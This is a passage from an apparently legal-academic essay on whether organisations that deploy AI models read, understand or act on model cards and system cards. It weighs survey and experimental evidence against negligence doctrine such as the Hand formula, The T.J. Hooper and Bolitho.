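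The state comptroller's office later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports. This is stronger evidence of neglect than the students' count, though the group is small and nobody has established that all 17 were violations.

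Some employers who ignore a compulsory audit may still read a voluntary model card, because reading a card in private carries much less risk than publishing an unfavourable audit, which gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim.

### Whether anyone opens the documents

Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 programmers who had used models from Hugging Face in their own software. Of these, 37.5% called documentation critical when choosing a model, second only to the model's size at 40.3%. Documentation came first by a small margin in a score that combined all the ratings.

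These answers probably exaggerate how much programmers read. Only about 5% of the 1,838 people invited took part, and people who spend 15 minutes on a survey about documentation are likely to care about it more than most. People can also consider a document critical without reading much of it. When asked how they check which earlier model a model derives from, 40% said they relied on the site's own labels and model cards, while about 15% inspected the model itself. The programmers and the publishers also gave significantly different answers about where 16 of 20 kinds of information belong, so even a willing reader may look in the wrong place.

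For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they chose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one of them put the share at 90%. Five had barely heard of leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score. One had consulted a provider's technical documentation before choosing a model to analyse video. The eight were students and postdocs, and a wrong choice would have done them little harm. Staff at a bank may also start with the model that everyone they know is using, even though the bank has lawyers and a purchasing department.

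In some organisations nobody asks for the documents. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities used AI from outside companies, and five could not build their own. Their purchasing rules scrutinised expensive contracts most closely, so employees could acquire free or cheap AI tools without the usual checks. Employees can therefore start using a general-purpose chatbot, which is free or costs a few dollars a month, without anyone reviewing it.

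Hugging Face's *User Studies* offers limited evidence that readers of model cards care about risks. Eight people ranked the sections of a model card in the order they would read them, and the section on bias, risks and limitations came second. But their ranking closely followed the order in which the question listed the sections, so it may partly reflect the questionnaire. When asked what they wanted to know about a model, they mentioned its task, its training data or how to use it more often than its risks.

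None of these studies counted how often people open a document, but a study published in 2014 by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen did so for software licences. Among 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The rate for system cards is probably higher, because organisations deploying a language model have much more at stake than someone buying a computer program. The study shows that this rate can be measured without a survey, because companies' websites can record the visits.

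AI providers could count visits to their system cards in the same way and ask business customers which pages they used. No provider is known to have published such figures. The federal government's claim that nobody used the source attributes in hospital software also lacks usage data to support it.

### Whether readers understand them

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed ten specialists in language technology and AI ethics a card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand the card or know what to do with the information. They also said the amount of text made it hard to skim, and six objected to the jargon. Only six of the ten had known about model cards before the study.

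The researchers then built an interactive card and gave it to 20 analysts without such training. The analysts could try their own sentences and see how the model performed for particular groups of people. The researchers concluded from the analysts' comments that interactivity and clear guidance help non-experts. But when Hugging Face showed its eight respondents a similar interactive card by one of these researchers, most found it overwhelming and preferred a short, ordinary page.

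The two results may be compatible, since the analysts had an hour to explore with an interviewer beside them, whereas many readers want an answer in five minutes. Both studies mainly collected opinions about the cards. A better test would give half the participants a card, ask everyone whether the model suited a particular job, and compare how many in each group answered correctly.

Researchers have tested understanding more directly with chemical safety sheets, which describe the dangers of the substances American workers handle. A 1991 study for the federal workplace safety agency found that literate workers understood only about 60% of the health and safety information on the sheets, although the law already required employers to train workers to use them. A deployer's staff may well understand a smaller share of a system card, because a model's behaviour depends on the deployer's instructions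 and data, whereas a substance's properties are fairly stable.

Some buyers do not want technical detail. A finance specialist in an American city told Kuehnert and colleagues that it did not matter how a program worked, only how it solved the city's problem. That is a sensible attitude for a software buyer, but the city still needs results from tests that resemble its own work to know whether a model solves the problem, and most of the vendors had left such results out of their forms.

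### Whether documents change decisions

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on whether a model card affects what people do. They selected popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a card of no more than 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 of them, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models they had left unchanged as controls.

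They added the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. Downloads of the first 26 models rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% increase for the models without new cards. Downloads of the other 16 rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while downloads of the comparison group did not change significantly. Across all 42 models, downloads rose by an average of about 12%.

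The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not explain why the results differ. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the increase. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, leaves the experiment out of its abstract and puts it among the supplementary figures, where the researchers still describe a "moderate effect".

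Even a reliable 29% rise in downloads would not show that anyone had read the cards. A page with more text is easier to find with a search engine and looks more professional, which could itself increase downloads. Software can also download the same model many times without anyone visiting its page. Downloads are an odd measure of success for a document meant to reveal faults. If a hospital's staff read that a model performs badly on children and decide not to use it, the card has served its purpose, but the model gets fewer downloads.

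There is some evidence of that kind of decision, but it is self-reported. Some programmers in the 2026 survey said that when a model's documentation was incomplete, they searched elsewhere, ran small tests or switched to a better documented model. One said they avoided using a model in anything like a finished product if important facts were still missing. Public employees told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vague answer on a form could lead to a useful conversation with the vendor.

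Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed kinds of AI documentation and 21 studies of how people use them. The four main benefits expected of documentation were informing users about risks, helping colleagues work together on those risks, making developers think about ethics, and improving development in general. They found little evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. Their table lists 11 studies of practitioners in research exercises but only six of practitioners in their own workplaces.

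There is better evidence about the people who write model documentation than about the people who read it. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in a model card while they develop a model, and the 16 people in their trial thought more carefully about ethics and about where the model would be used. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (2022), Chang and Custis interviewed 24 practitioners who produce documentation. Some said old records helped new colleagues and stopped teams from repeating mistakes. The researchers had chosen these people because documentation was part of their work, yet even they found it hard to persuade others of its value. One said practitioners got "very little benefit" from the model cards they wrote.

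A deployer hopes for a different benefit, which is to learn about a danger from someone else's document and then avoid it. For prescription drugs, researchers can measure this by comparing prescriptions before and after a new warning. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration strengthened the warning on its label, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about it. Walter Smalley and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2000 that the share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24%, from 30% to 28% and from 60% to 58% at the three sites they studied.

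American courts trust doctors more than any other professionals to read a warning and act on it, and this warning was short, official and about a risk of death. Some doctors may have read it and decided that a patient needed the drug anyway. Even so, a provider that puts a general warning in the middle of a 319-page system card should expect it to change very little.

### Common practice and the standard of care

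Suppose an insurer's model gives customers wrong information about their cover, and the system card had described the fault. The insurer might argue in court that hardly any insurers read system cards. It would have trouble proving this, because nobody has measured how many deployers read them. The best survey of users questioned 95 programmers, and the interviews with academics don't show what insurers do. An expert witness who had worked for several insurers could give better evidence.

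If the insurer did prove the practice, that would help its case but not decide it, because the court in *The T.J. Hooper* held that a whole trade may be careless. The court should consider the reason for the practice when deciding how much weight to give it. Some of the programmers in the 2026 survey ran their own tests when the documentation was poor, and a court could reasonably accept testing in place of reading, because a good test shows how the model performs on the deployer's task. If most firms in an industry neither read the documentation nor test the model, they leave the risk with their customers.

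A court should be especially sceptical when a city reviews only expensive purchases. A price threshold makes sense for protecting the city's budget, but the Hand formula depends on how much harm a tool could do. A free chatbot that advises tenants about eviction can cause more harm than an expensive program that schedules road repairs, and a city that exempts the chatbot because it is free has not considered that harm.

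The formula can also account for how often reading fails to help. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer's model has a fault that will cost customers $100,000 unless the insurer addresses it. There is a 40% chance that the system card describes the fault. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the employee who reads the card sees why the fault matters, and then a 50% chance that the insurer acts on it. Reading the card would avert 10% of the loss on average, or $10,000, so it is worth doing if it takes two days and costs $2,000.

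If the only document is a vague form from a vendor, the chance that it describes the fault might be 4%, and reading it would reduce the expected loss by only $1,000. The insurer would do better to spend the $2,000 on testing. It would still have to open the form to find out that it is vague, but that takes a few minutes.

The insurer should not get credit for the chance that it would have ignored the warning. In the English case *Bolitho*, a doctor had failed to attend a child who was struggling to breathe, and the hospital authority argued that she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. The House of Lords said that this would be no defence if leaving the child without a tube would have been negligent. Similarly, an insurer that admits it would have read the warning and carried on has a defence only if carrying on would have been reasonable. Leaving out the chance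 that the insurer would have ignored the warning raises the average saving from $10,000 to $20,000.

Studies of whether readers understand model documentation give deployers a better argument than any evidence that others do not read it. After an accident, the claimant's lawyers will pick out the one relevant paragraph from hundreds of pages, and its importance will seem obvious. But the doctrine of constructive knowledge should cover only what a reasonable reader would have recognised as important beforehand. If ten specialists doubted that an ordinary analyst could use a short model card, a small clinic can plausibly say that it would have missed a sentence about test scores in a system card.

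The argument is weaker for a large insurer, which can hire someone who understands the document. It also does not excuse a clinic that read the card, realised it could not understand the card and went ahead without asking anyone.
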